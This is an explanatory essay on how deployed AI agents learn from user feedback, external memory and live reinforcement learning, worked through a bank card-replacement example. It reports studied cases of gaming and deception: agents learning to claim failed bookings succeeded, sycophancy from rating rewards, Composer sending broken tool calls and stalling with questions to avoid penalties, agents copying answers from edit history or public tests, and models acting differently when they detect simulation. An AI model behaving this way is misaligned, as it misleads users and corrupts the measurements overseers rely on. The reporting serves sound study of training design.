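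Liu and colleagues at New York University used a stronger model to rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, then fine-tuned weaker models on the rewrites, with mixed results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, one model's score rose from 6.09 to 6.86 when the rewrites were based on the complaints, and to 6.38 when they weren't. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, the same model's score fell from 26.0 to 23.4 with the complaints and rose to 28.0 without them. This may be because a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

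Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such comparisons undervalue feedback because the judges miss the improvement. They had two models repair faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, the larger model fixed 89% of the problems with feedback and 70% without it, while the smaller one fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without it. But when only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, a judge model preferred it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

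Those figures are rough because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check that decided which answers counted as fixed. The study also tested repairs to single answers, not models trained on many such repairs, so it does not overturn the WildBench result. But it gives the bank a reason to measure whether replacement cards arrive instead of asking another model which reply reads better.

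### Practising after a single piece of feedback

The agent also gets only one attempt at a real customer's request, because the bank cannot ask someone to request the same replacement eight times while the agent tries variations. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEAL, a testbed with this restriction. It contains 4,200 office and AI-research tasks, 400 of which are reserved for final tests. On each of the other tasks, the agent gets one live attempt, followed by a score and a comment from a simulated user.

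Their training method also uses that feedback to score practice attempts. The system saves a copy of the files before the live attempt, and the agent later makes seven more attempts in separate copies, without access to the feedback. A frozen copy of the original model uses the feedback and the live attempt to write a marking scheme, then scores each practice attempt against it. Training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The comparison excludes the user's score for the live attempt because the model gives higher scores than the user would for the same work, so a good live attempt would look poor beside the practice attempts.

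With a small model, Gemma4-E4B-IT, the practice method raised average live scores over the frozen model by 10.7 points on the research tasks and 4.5 points on the office tasks. Training on the live attempts alone raised research scores by 5.6 points and lowered office scores by 0.4. The better of two methods that stored lessons outside the model raised them by 2.5 and 0.9 points, respectively, although on the reserved office tasks it came within about a point of the practice method.

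Extra practice attempts help only if the scoring is accurate enough. Tan and colleagues prove that picking the best-scored attempt beats a single attempt on average whenever the expected gain from having more attempts exceeds twice the largest scoring error. Bias that affects all attempts equally doesn't count toward this error. For example, if a single attempt averages 0.4 and the best of seven averages 0.6, scoring errors below 0.1 cannot cancel the gain.

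To practise replacing a card, the model would need a copy of the card system that, like the real one, rejects an order while the old card is open. In a mock-up based on the manual, the wrong procedure would succeed, and the model would give it a good mark unless the customer's comment had mentioned the old card.

### How ratings can teach false promises

Suppose customers ask the bank for refunds that its rules don't allow. They give a thumbs up to 30% of correct refusals but to 80% of false promises that the money is on its way, because they learn the truth only later. At first, the agent makes the false promise in 5% of cases, and each month the bank trains it on the replies that customers liked.

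Out of 1,000 requests, 950 refusals get 285 likes and 50 false promises get 40, so false promises make up 12% of the liked replies. If each round of training teaches the agent to copy the mix of liked replies, that share rises to 27% after the second round, 50% after the third and 88% after the fifth. The approval rate climbs from 32.5% to about 74%, so the agent appears to improve steadily in the bank's figures. This happens even if every customer rates honestly, and some people may give false ratings on purpose.

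Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this effect by training Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the agent's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the agent admitted the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, a chatbot giving therapy-like advice learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who would reward it, even when they were only 2% of all users. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, so the results show that this behaviour can emerge but don't measure how often it does.

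On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

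The update changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed. But the episode does show how users' approval can hide a problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update.

Han and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because Meta assigned users at random to different versions of its chatbot. The version trained hardest to attract heart reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline, but it had scored lower on helpfulness and safety before release. The program that predicted hearts also sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users rarely react to them with a heart. Too much of this training led to replies that repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", an example of reward hacking, which means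 raising the measured score without achieving what it was meant to track. Cursor, a maker of coding software, has also encountered reward hacking when training on live use.

### Delayed outcomes, audits and filters

The bank could wait before it counts a rating, and cancel the thumbs up if a promised refund doesn't arrive. The agent would then no longer be rewarded for false promises, but it may give hundreds of bad answers before the first outcomes come in. Other delayed measures are harder to connect to a particular reply. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, can be much harder to predict from the replies.

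Audits can catch false promises sooner. Suppose staff check a random 5% of replies against the bank's records, and the system deducts points for each false promise they find. A false promise earns 0.5 more likes on average than a refusal, so the deduction has to be worth more than 10 likes for refusals to score higher on average. If staff check only 1%, it has to be worth more than 50. Audits also find only what the auditors recognise as wrong. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good.

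Filtering removes bad examples before training, but an agent can learn to get around the filter. When Williams and colleagues used another model to discard harmful conversations, the booking agent stopped lying about its errors and started talking users out of booking. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

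A filter with access to the bank's records would do better than one that reads only the conversation. It could compare every promised refund with the payment system and reject the false ones. But it would not catch an agent that had persuaded a customer not to ask for a refund they were owed.

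## Storing lessons outside the model

The least invasive way for a system to keep a correction is to write it into an external memory, a searchable store outside the model. A new lesson takes effect at once, and staff can read, edit or delete it.

### How the card rule enters the store

In the memory system that Tablan and colleagues describe, the agent writes its lessons after a conversation with a customer, when the software gives it the outcome and prompts it to reflect. It saves nothing during the conversation, because at that point it may be confident and wrong.

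The feedback determines what the agent may write. If the bank reports only that the replacement failed, the agent must write only a warning that names the action that went wrong, without guessing at the right one. The next agent would then have a warning that the manual's procedure fails for damaged cards, but no alternative to follow.

If the bank also supplies the correction, the agent receives the steps that worked and a list of the differences from its own steps. Here the list has one entry, which is that the member of staff closed the old card before ordering. The agent turns this into a single rule. The WHEN part describes what the customer wants and what sets the case apart from similar ones, and the THEN part copies the correct actions exactly. With invented names for the bank's tools, the entry might read:

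> Title: VERIFIED RULE: replacing a damaged card
>
> Search question: How do I replace a customer's damaged card?
>
> Rule: WHEN a customer says a card is damaged and asks for a new one, THEN run close_card on the damaged card with the reason "damaged", and then run order_replacement. Do not order the replacement while the old card is open. The reason for this restriction is not documented.

The last sentence is there because the agent may give a reason only if a tool result in the conversation supports it. The agent has seen that closing the card first works, but not why.

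Before the rule is saved, a program checks that it contains every decisive detail of the correction. If the agent had written "deal with the old card first", the program would reject the entry and report that close_card was missing. The memory service then rejects trivial entries and malicious ones, which could misdirect every agent that reads the store. If the store already holds the same lesson, the service counts the new entry as further evidence for the old one.

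When the next customer reports a damaged card, the agent sees a reminder to search the store before answering and to reread any verified rule before taking a serious step. It finds the rule, closes the card and orders the replacement. However, the agent must also follow the bank's documents wherever they conflict with its memory, so it might mistake the extra step for a conflict with the manual and skip it. Correcting the manual as well would remove that risk.

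Afterwards the agent rates the entries it retrieved. The ratings have to reflect the outcome, so after a failure the agent marks down any entry that recommended the action it took. Well-rated entries appear higher in later searches, and the service removes entries that have decayed. The card rule should be retired once the bank repairs its card system.

### A test on 97 banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues tested the system on all 97 tasks in Shi and colleagues' simulated bank. A task counts as solved if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. Each agent made four passes through the full set of tasks. The stateless baseline could search the documents but kept nothing between passes. One memory agent learned only from verdicts on whether it had solved each task, and another also received the correct actions after each failure.

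| Model and feedback | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 0.064 | 13 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 0.103 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 0.170 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 0.248 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 0.397 | 62 | 0.83 |

The improvement came between passes, as expected if the stored lessons caused it. With corrections, the number of tasks solved rose from 9 on the first pass to 23 on the fourth for Mistral Large, and from 26 to 48 for Claude Sonnet 5. The baselines stayed roughly flat.

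Corrections helped most with tasks that the baseline never solved. Mistral Large had 84 such tasks. It solved 22 of them at least once with corrections, but only 5 with verdicts. The card rule is probably a task of this kind, because a verdict doesn't reveal the missing step.

The hold rate is the chance that an agent that solves a task on one pass solves it again on the next. Even an agent without memory repeats many of its successes, because some tasks are easy for it, so each rate should be compared with the same model's rate without memory. Mistral Large had a hold rate of 0.65 with corrections, only slightly above its 0.61 without memory. It often failed a task it had just solved, even when the store held a rule for that task. Claude Sonnet 5 did better, with 0.83 against 0.70, although the 95% interval for that difference runs from 0.01 to 0.26. Mistral Large with verdicts had the highest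 rate, 0.88, probably because it was mostly repeating solutions it had found itself, but that rate is based on only 16 tasks.

The benchmark's usual measure of reliability, pass^k, hides this kind of learning. It is the chance that k of a task's four attempts, picked at random, all succeeded. For a task with c successes,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(4, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose the agent fails a task, stores the correction and then succeeds three times, which gives the record 0111. The task scores 3/4 = 0.75 at k = 1, 3/6 = 0.5 at k = 2, 1/4 = 0.25 at k = 3, and 0 at k = 4. On pass^4, an agent that had to fail once in order to learn gets the same score as one that never learned at all. All three versions of Mistral Large scored 0.031 on pass^4, or 3 tasks out of 97, although the one with corrections succeeded more than two and a half times as often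 as the baseline.

### Learning or looking up answers

These results may only reflect stored answers, because the agent attempts the same tasks four times and receives the correct actions after a failure.

Tablan and colleagues reply that the agent never sees the hidden description of a task and has to recognise the situation from a new conversation with a simulated customer, who doesn't behave the same way each time. They also point to a transfer test, in which each model used a frozen copy of the store the other had built from corrections. If the entries had been shorthand that only the model that wrote them could use, neither model should have gained, but both did. Mistral Large's score rose from 0.064 to 0.289 with Claude Sonnet 5's store, well above the 0.170 it reached with its own. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.248 to 0.314 with the store built by Mistral Large, a much weaker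 model.

The reply answers only part of the objection. The transfer test used the same 97 tasks, so a second agent could also have benefited from stored answers specific to those tasks. The first pass is a better test of whether lessons from one task help with different ones. By the time the agent reached the last tasks of that pass, the store already held lessons from most of the others, yet the success rate was about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where each task tends to depend on its own rule, and acknowledge that they did not measure generalisation to new types of task.

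An agent that recognises a damaged-card case and applies a known fix is still useful to the bank, because such cases keep coming in. But the results give no reason to expect that a lesson about damaged cards will help with disputed payments.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Each condition ran only once, and the feedback was always correct, which real customers' reactions are not. The study didn't compare the store with simply leaving earlier conversations in the context. Tablan and colleagues sell the memory system, but they have released their test software and data, so others can repeat the experiment.

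### Four other designs

A bank may not have a reliable verdict for every conversation. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The agent then extracts strategies from its successes and warnings from its failures, and stores each lesson with a title and a one-sentence description. For a new task, the system finds the entries from the most similar past tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions.

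On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, this raised the success rates of three models by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points over the same agents without memory. With the first of those models, storing raw records of past attempts gained only 1.6 points, so condensing an attempt into a lesson seems to help. However, the method depends on the judge, and Kongsilp's tests showed that polite thanks can easily mislead a judge.

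ReasoningBank adds new entries without revising the old ones. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a single long list, called a playbook, and edits it as the agent works. One component attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into small changes to the list. Each item has counters for how often it helped or did harm. Ordinary code merges the changes and removes near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole list.

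In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, the method raised a model's average score from 42.4 to 59.5. The agent never saw the correct answers, but it could tell whether its code had run. Without such a signal, the method can make results worse. In a test on labelling financial documents, accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 when the system had no correct answers to learn from, and rose to 76.7 when it had them. A long playbook also takes more computation to process, although in one test the provider could reuse earlier computation for 91.8% of the input.

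*CASCADE* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores complete solved cases and learns which one to fetch. It treats the choice as a contextual bandit, a standard problem in which a program picks among options, receives feedback only on the one it picked, and improves with practice. The system favours cases it predicts will lead to success, and adds a bonus for cases whose results are uncertain, because trying those provides more information.

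Across 12 tasks, including diagnosis and legal prediction, the average success rate was 66.68%, compared with 63.76% for the same system without learned retrieval. So most of the benefit came from having the cases rather than from learning which ones to retrieve. At the bank, trying an uncertain case would mean experimenting on a real customer. CASCADE also keeps only successes, so an agent that always follows the manual and always fails would have no card case to store. When a small model never recommended the right medication, every method that Guo and colleagues tried failed with it.

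*Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system in which an expert must approve each new rule before it takes effect. The expert looks at a mistake and describes the fix in ordinary language. A model then drafts a rule, and a program tests it. The model broadens the rule if it doesn't apply to the case it was meant to fix, and narrows it if it also applies to unintended cases. After up to three rounds, the expert sees the result, with a warning if the rule still applies too broadly.

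Agent Gym applies a rule only when exact conditions hold. For the card, these could be that the customer wants a replacement, that the reason is damage and that the old card is open. This is much more precise than searching for similar text, but it needs structured data, so something must first turn the customer's story into fields. The system also corrects the agent's output after the agent has produced it, which means the bank would have to hold each order until the rules had run. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues have a working version for invoices but give no accuracy results, so it is hard to say how much the extra control helps or hurts.

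### Learning new tasks while keeping the old ones

Most of these tests used similar tasks throughout, but a bank's agent may spend one month on card replacements and the next on a new savings account. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the work changes by giving agents built on Gemini 3.6 Flash four streams of tasks, in blocks of 50.

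In the first stream, the agent queried three databases in turn. In the second, the tools stayed the same but the right way of working changed. The third moved from simulated science experiments to tool use and then to databases, and the fourth combined all these kinds of change. Nobody told the agent when a block had ended. After each block, the researchers tested it on separate tasks from every group in the stream.

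They measured two things. Plasticity, P, is how much the agent has improved on each group of tasks by the end of that group's own block:

P = (1/K) Σ (A[τₖ, k] − Bₖ)

K is the number of groups, Bₖ is the accuracy on group k before any learning, and A[t, k] is the accuracy on group k at point t in the stream. Group k's block ends at τₖ. Stability, S, counts the losses on a group while the agent is learning something else:

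S = −(1/K) Σ (Iₖ + Fₖ)

Iₖ is interference, the average drop below Bₖ at the tests before group k's block begins. Fₖ is forgetting, the drop from the end of group k's block to the end of the stream. Improvements count as zero in both, so a gain on one group can't offset a loss on another, and the best possible stability is 0.

In the first block of the second stream, the agent had to ask the user for details missing from a request. In the second block, every request was complete and needless questions counted against the agent. With ReasoningBank, accuracy on the first block's tasks was 12.5 points above its starting level after that block, but only 4.5 points above it at the end of the stream, so forgetting was 8.0. Accuracy on the second block's tasks fell 1.5 points below its starting level before that block began, and finished 4.5 points above it. Plasticity was therefore (12.5 + 4.5)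 / 2 = 8.5, and stability was −(8.0 + 1.5) / 2, or about −4.8.

The study compared ReasoningBank with two methods that rewrite the agent's own instructions. Averaged over the four streams, the results in percentage points were:

| Method | What it changes | Gain at the end | Plasticity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Separate entries, one fetched per task | +2.5 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
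| GEPA | A strategy section that every task shares | +3.7 | +6.2 | −4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | Instructions, memory files and control code | +1.4 | +2.2 | −2.1 |

GEPA learned the most and lost the most because whatever it writes into the shared section affects every later task. After two blocks of database work, its instructions were to explore with lookup tools, which made the agent less likely to ask users for missing details when that became the right thing to do. ReasoningBank's entries affect only tasks similar to the ones they came from, so they help with fewer tasks and do less damage.

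Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity. GEPA clearly fits this pattern. Meta-Harness fits it less well, because on average it was slightly worse than ReasoningBank on both measures. In two streams, Meta-Harness looked stable mainly because it rejected at least half of its proposed changes. When the researchers made it accept the best proposal each time, its stability there fell from −0.3 to −3.1 and from −0.5 to −5.5.

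### Similar requests that need opposite handling

The forgetting in the second stream came from what Chen and colleagues call retrieval collision. The requests in the two blocks used almost the same words, so by the end the search often returned the wrong lesson, even though ReasoningBank had never deleted the lessons about asking for missing details. In 52% of the tests where the agent should have asked a question, it received a lesson from the block that rewarded acting at once. The reverse happened in 46% of the tests where it should have acted at once.

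A stricter similarity threshold would not have helped, because the closest match from the wrong group and the closest match from the right group both scored about 0.84 on average, where 1 means identical.

The card rule can collide in the same way. Suppose two customers write, "I can't use my card and I need a new one before Friday." The first customer's card has snapped in half. The second customer has mislaid a card that is probably in a coat at home. For mislaid cards, the bank freezes the card and waits a day, because freezing can be undone, unlike closing. If the search uses the opening message, it returns the damaged-card rule for both customers, so the second customer's card is closed and no longer works when they find it that evening.

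Tablan and colleagues have a remedy for such pairs. When the agent finds a verified rule that looks right for a case but prescribes the wrong action, it combines the two into one entry with branches:

> WHEN a customer cannot use a card and asks for a new one: IF the customer says the card is damaged, THEN run close_card and then order_replacement; IF the customer says the card is misplaced and may turn up, THEN run freeze_card and do not close the card. Supersedes: replacing a damaged card.

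Each branch must depend on something the customer says or does, so the entry also shows the agent what to ask. But the agent can write the second branch only after it has handled a mislaid card and been corrected, so the first such customer may still lose a working card. A human reviewer could prevent this by asking how far the original rule extends.

Another remedy is to file lessons by type of task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, tested this with an agent that repaired faulty programs. Without any learning, the agent scored 0.775. Its score fell to 0.713 when it applied its new lessons to every task, but rose to 0.816 when it used the same lessons only for the type of fault each came from.

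In a separate test, the researchers deliberately gave the agent the wrong lesson. It scored 0.686 with the wrong lesson, 0.764 with its original instructions, and 0.862 with the right lesson. An agent that isn't sure which lesson applies may therefore do better without one.

Filing lessons by type works only if the system can identify the type. When a trained classifier replaced the known labels, the score over a full run fell from 0.848 to 0.810. A second, stronger model already scored 0.909 without learning and showed no clear gain. At the bank, a single label for all card replacements would group damaged cards with mislaid ones, so the labels have to be specific enough to separate cases that need different handling.

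### Rules that go out of date

A correct rule can become wrong when the world changes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which some facts were later reversed. Memories that only added entries then did worse than no memory, while those that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate.

Some outdated rules can be detected because their ratings fall. If the bank changes its card system so that closing the old card blocks the replacement, orders will start to fail and the rule's ratings will drop. Even then, Tablan and colleagues' instructions slow the correction, because the agent is not allowed to weaken a verified rule. It can only save a separate note about the conflict, and both entries remain until the memory service reconciles them.

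The harder case is a rule that has become unnecessary. Suppose the bank repairs the fault, and replacements now go through while the old card is open. An agent that follows the old rule still succeeds every time, so the verdicts and ratings stay good. But customers whose damaged cards still work in shops lose them several days earlier than necessary. Nobody can detect this from outcome verdicts, because the agent never tries ordering a replacement while the old card is open.

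Someone has to notice that the repair affects the rule. Agent Gym records who approved each rule, when, and for which cases, and lets staff switch a rule off without deleting it. Its developers also plan to flag rules that have not applied to any case for some time, but that check would miss the card rule, which applies every day. A bank could instead list the tools each rule mentions and recheck every rule that mentions close_card whenever the card system changes.

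### What compression removes

Stores of lessons and the conversations in an agent's context both grow over time. Many systems handle this through compaction, in which a model replaces a long text with a shorter one. Compaction can remove the details that made a lesson useful.

Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in a single step with an earlier method, in which the model rewrote all its notes after each task. After 60 tasks the notes had reached 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

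The loss can also be gradual. In the fourth stream of Chen and colleagues' study, GEPA had written 3,386 characters of advice about databases. When the work moved on to other tools, it condensed that advice to 1,034 characters. By the end of the stream, it had lost its 4-point gain on one of the databases.

The agent gets no warning that information is missing. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found that compaction removed 60% of the facts in a full context and 54% of a project's constraints. No error appeared, and the model went back to reasonable defaults. For a damaged card, the default is to follow the manual's procedure, which fails.

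Compaction can also remove safety rules. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested a common form of compaction on the instructions of 50 real agents, and only half of the safety constraints remained. It gives the example of a medical agent that loses the line about a patient's penicillin allergy and then recommends amoxicillin, a related drug.

Compressing lessons safely is difficult because the model has to decide what will matter later. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that any mistake it makes enters the store permanently. For example, a model might reasonably merge thirty rules about cards into "check the card's status and follow the replacement procedure", which omits the instruction to close the card first.

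It is safer to keep each rule as a separate entry and change only the entry that needs it, as Zhang and colleagues do. *Facts as First Class Objects* also recommends storing facts individually, so that the system can look one up without rewriting the rest. However, this makes the store larger and leaves more similar entries in it, so collisions are more likely. The bank could merge true duplicates, provided it keeps the original case records for as long as privacy rules allow. If a merged rule starts to fail, staff can then look up the record of the first damaged card and see what their colleague did.

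## Updating the weights from live use

A lesson in an external memory helps only if the search finds it and the model applies it. Training can build a behaviour into the model itself, and a few companies now do this with records of live use. Cursor, which makes coding software, has published one of the fullest accounts. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 and has recently renamed the product Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*), but the account uses the old name.

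### One cycle of live training

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A programmer describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a reinforcement-learning loop that can release a new version as often as every five hours.

The cycle starts when Cursor serves one version of the model to its users. The editor logs how they respond to the model's work, collecting billions of tokens per cycle. Cursor converts those logs into rewards, which are numbers that rate what the model did. The training program then adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Because an update that improves one skill can damage another, Cursor next runs regression tests to check that the new version isn't worse than the old one. These include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its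 own engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, the new version goes live and the cycle starts again.

At the bank, the same loop might serve one version of the support agent in the morning, log its card orders, and give a reward of 1 for each replacement that went through and 0 for each that failed. By the afternoon, it would be serving a version with slightly updated weights.

Distributing a new version so often is hard because a large model can take up about a terabyte. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs part of the system, explain that a training step doesn't change every weight, so they send only the changes. These can be about 20 times smaller than the full model, and the serving computers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load them.

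Cursor measured the loop's effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users waited for a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and they are hard to judge because the post doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error. The shorter wait may also have reduced complaints without any improvement in the code. Because the loop trains on users' responses, the first two figures probably measure something close to the reward itself, and they don't measure how often the code was correct.

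### From rewards to new weights

Cursor first used live training on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method behind it, known as the policy gradient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the policy is the model. The method lets the model vary its behaviour at random, observes which actions earn high rewards, and makes those actions more likely. In symbols,

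∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ],

where J is the average reward, θ is the weights, s is the situation, a is the action, R is the reward and π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to that action. E means the average over everything the model does, and ∇ is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. So for each logged action, the training program finds the change that would make the action more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results.

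Cursor does much of Composer's training in simulation, where the model can attempt the same task several times. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company scores each attempt against the others in its group. Suppose the bank had a practice copy of its card system, and the agent tried four times to replace a damaged card. It closed the old card first only in attempts 1 and 4, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Subtracting the average, 0.5, from each reward gives the attempts' advantages: +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5.

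Suppose a toy model has a single weight, z, and closes the old card first with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.5 when z is 0. Then ∇ log π is 1 − p = 0.5 when the model closes the card first and −p = −0.5 when it doesn't. A successful attempt therefore contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a failed one contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so all four attempts push z upwards. With a step size of 0.4, z rises by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the chance of closing the card first rises from 50% to about 52.5%. Real training makes many small changes like this to billions of weights at once.

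Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the earlier formula for credit, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here that is 0.5, so the advantages would become +1 and −1. Cursor leaves out the division because it can greatly exaggerate small differences. For example, if four attempts all succeed but one loses 0.04 for being long-winded, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.96. With the division, the long-winded attempt gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a failed attempt in a group with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Without the division, the two advantages are −0.03 and −0.75.

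Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that a simulation might make 16 or 128 attempts at one task, while a real user supplies only one. Without other attempts at the same task, the training program has to compare that attempt with something else, such as the average reward over many different requests. This comparison is noisier because an attempt can score above or below the average just because the request was easy or hard.

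Live training can't build a useful model from nothing because, as Cassano pointed out, people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback. Strange answers in live use also spoil people's work, whereas in simulation they waste only computing time. Cursor therefore trains Composer in simulation first. Live use then adds real programmers, who, as Jackson and colleagues note, are much harder to simulate than their computers.

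### Why the logs must be fresh

The policy-gradient formula holds only for actions that come from the model being trained, which are called on-policy data. After a single update, the logged actions come from a slightly different model. Cursor aims to keep its data fully or almost fully on-policy by using short cycles.

Suppose the bank's agent apologises too much and customers complain. One update on today's logs reduces the apologies to a sensible number. If the bank keeps training on the same logs, each update makes the agent apologise even less, because the logs still contain the old agent's excessive apologies. Eventually the agent doesn't apologise even when the bank has lost somebody's card. Jackson and colleagues give such over-correction as one reason to avoid older data.

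They also report that rewards from live use are noisy, so each update needs a large batch. The logs must also be recent. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and in the earlier post Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. A bank with a few thousand conversations a day might have to choose between batches that are too small and logs from versions it has already replaced.

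Slow feedback makes this harder. Composer's users typically respond within an hour, but a complaint about a misdirected card at the bank could take two weeks to arrive. A loop that updates the model every five hours could produce more than 60 versions in that time. Cursor expects a similar problem as its agents take on longer tasks, because users will return less often. It also expects their feedback to be clearer, since they will be judging finished work. Cassano said Cursor was shortening its cycle for now and would have to lengthen it later.

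### When a suggestion is worth making

Tab's reward shows how a few numbers can set an agent's caution. A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, so sometimes the model should offer nothing. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified scheme for a model that should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making the suggestion is

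0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

At a 40% chance, a suggestion earns 0.15 on average, so the model should make it. At 20% it earns −0.05, so the model should show nothing. The model never has to output the probability, because training favours suggestions that tend to clear the threshold. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

The same arithmetic works for any threshold t if success earns 1 − t and failure earns −t. A bank that wanted its agent to close a card only when closing it was at least 90% likely to be right could set the rewards at 0.1 and −0.9. With an 80% chance of being right, closing the card would then earn −0.1 on average, less than the 0 for leaving it open.

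The logs also need a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method. The imitation records a suggestion as accepted when the programmer presses the Tab key, and as rejected when the programmer makes another edit or ten seconds pass without a press. It therefore records a rejection when a programmer looks away for ten seconds to answer a colleague. Acceptance is also weak evidence that the code works, for the same reasons that a thumbs up is weak evidence that a customer got the right answer.

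The Tab model that Cursor trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit seems to have come from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

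A score of 0 for doing nothing is intentional in Tab, but in Composer a score of 0 has twice given the model a way to avoid difficult work.

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the tool call was invalid, presumably because a malformed call seemed to teach nothing. Suppose that success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing some task. An honest attempt then scores

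0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

on average. A discarded attempt has no effect on training, which amounts to a score of 0. With these numbers, breaking the tool call is the better choice on every task with less than a 50% chance of success. Composer learned to do just that, and sent broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call now scores −1, so an honest attempt at −0.6 is better.

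In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some of the questions were useful, since an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward would eventually have favoured editing over asking, and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward until the rate of editing stabilised.

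The bank would face the same problem if its agent could hand requests to staff without a penalty. With a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, the agent would hand over any request it had less than a 50% chance of completing successfully. A small penalty for each handover, say −0.3, lowers that threshold to 35%, because attempting a request with success probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is greater than −0.3 when p is greater than 0.35. Acting on a 35% chance might be acceptable for suggesting a help page, but it is reckless for closing a card, so the bank would need different rewards for different actions.

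Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also easier to discover. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt to game the reward helps expose a flaw in the training setup. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes agents that cheated on Cursor's simulated tasks by searching a project's edit history for the finished solution or looking online for copies of public tests with the answers. Cassano added that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in the simulation.

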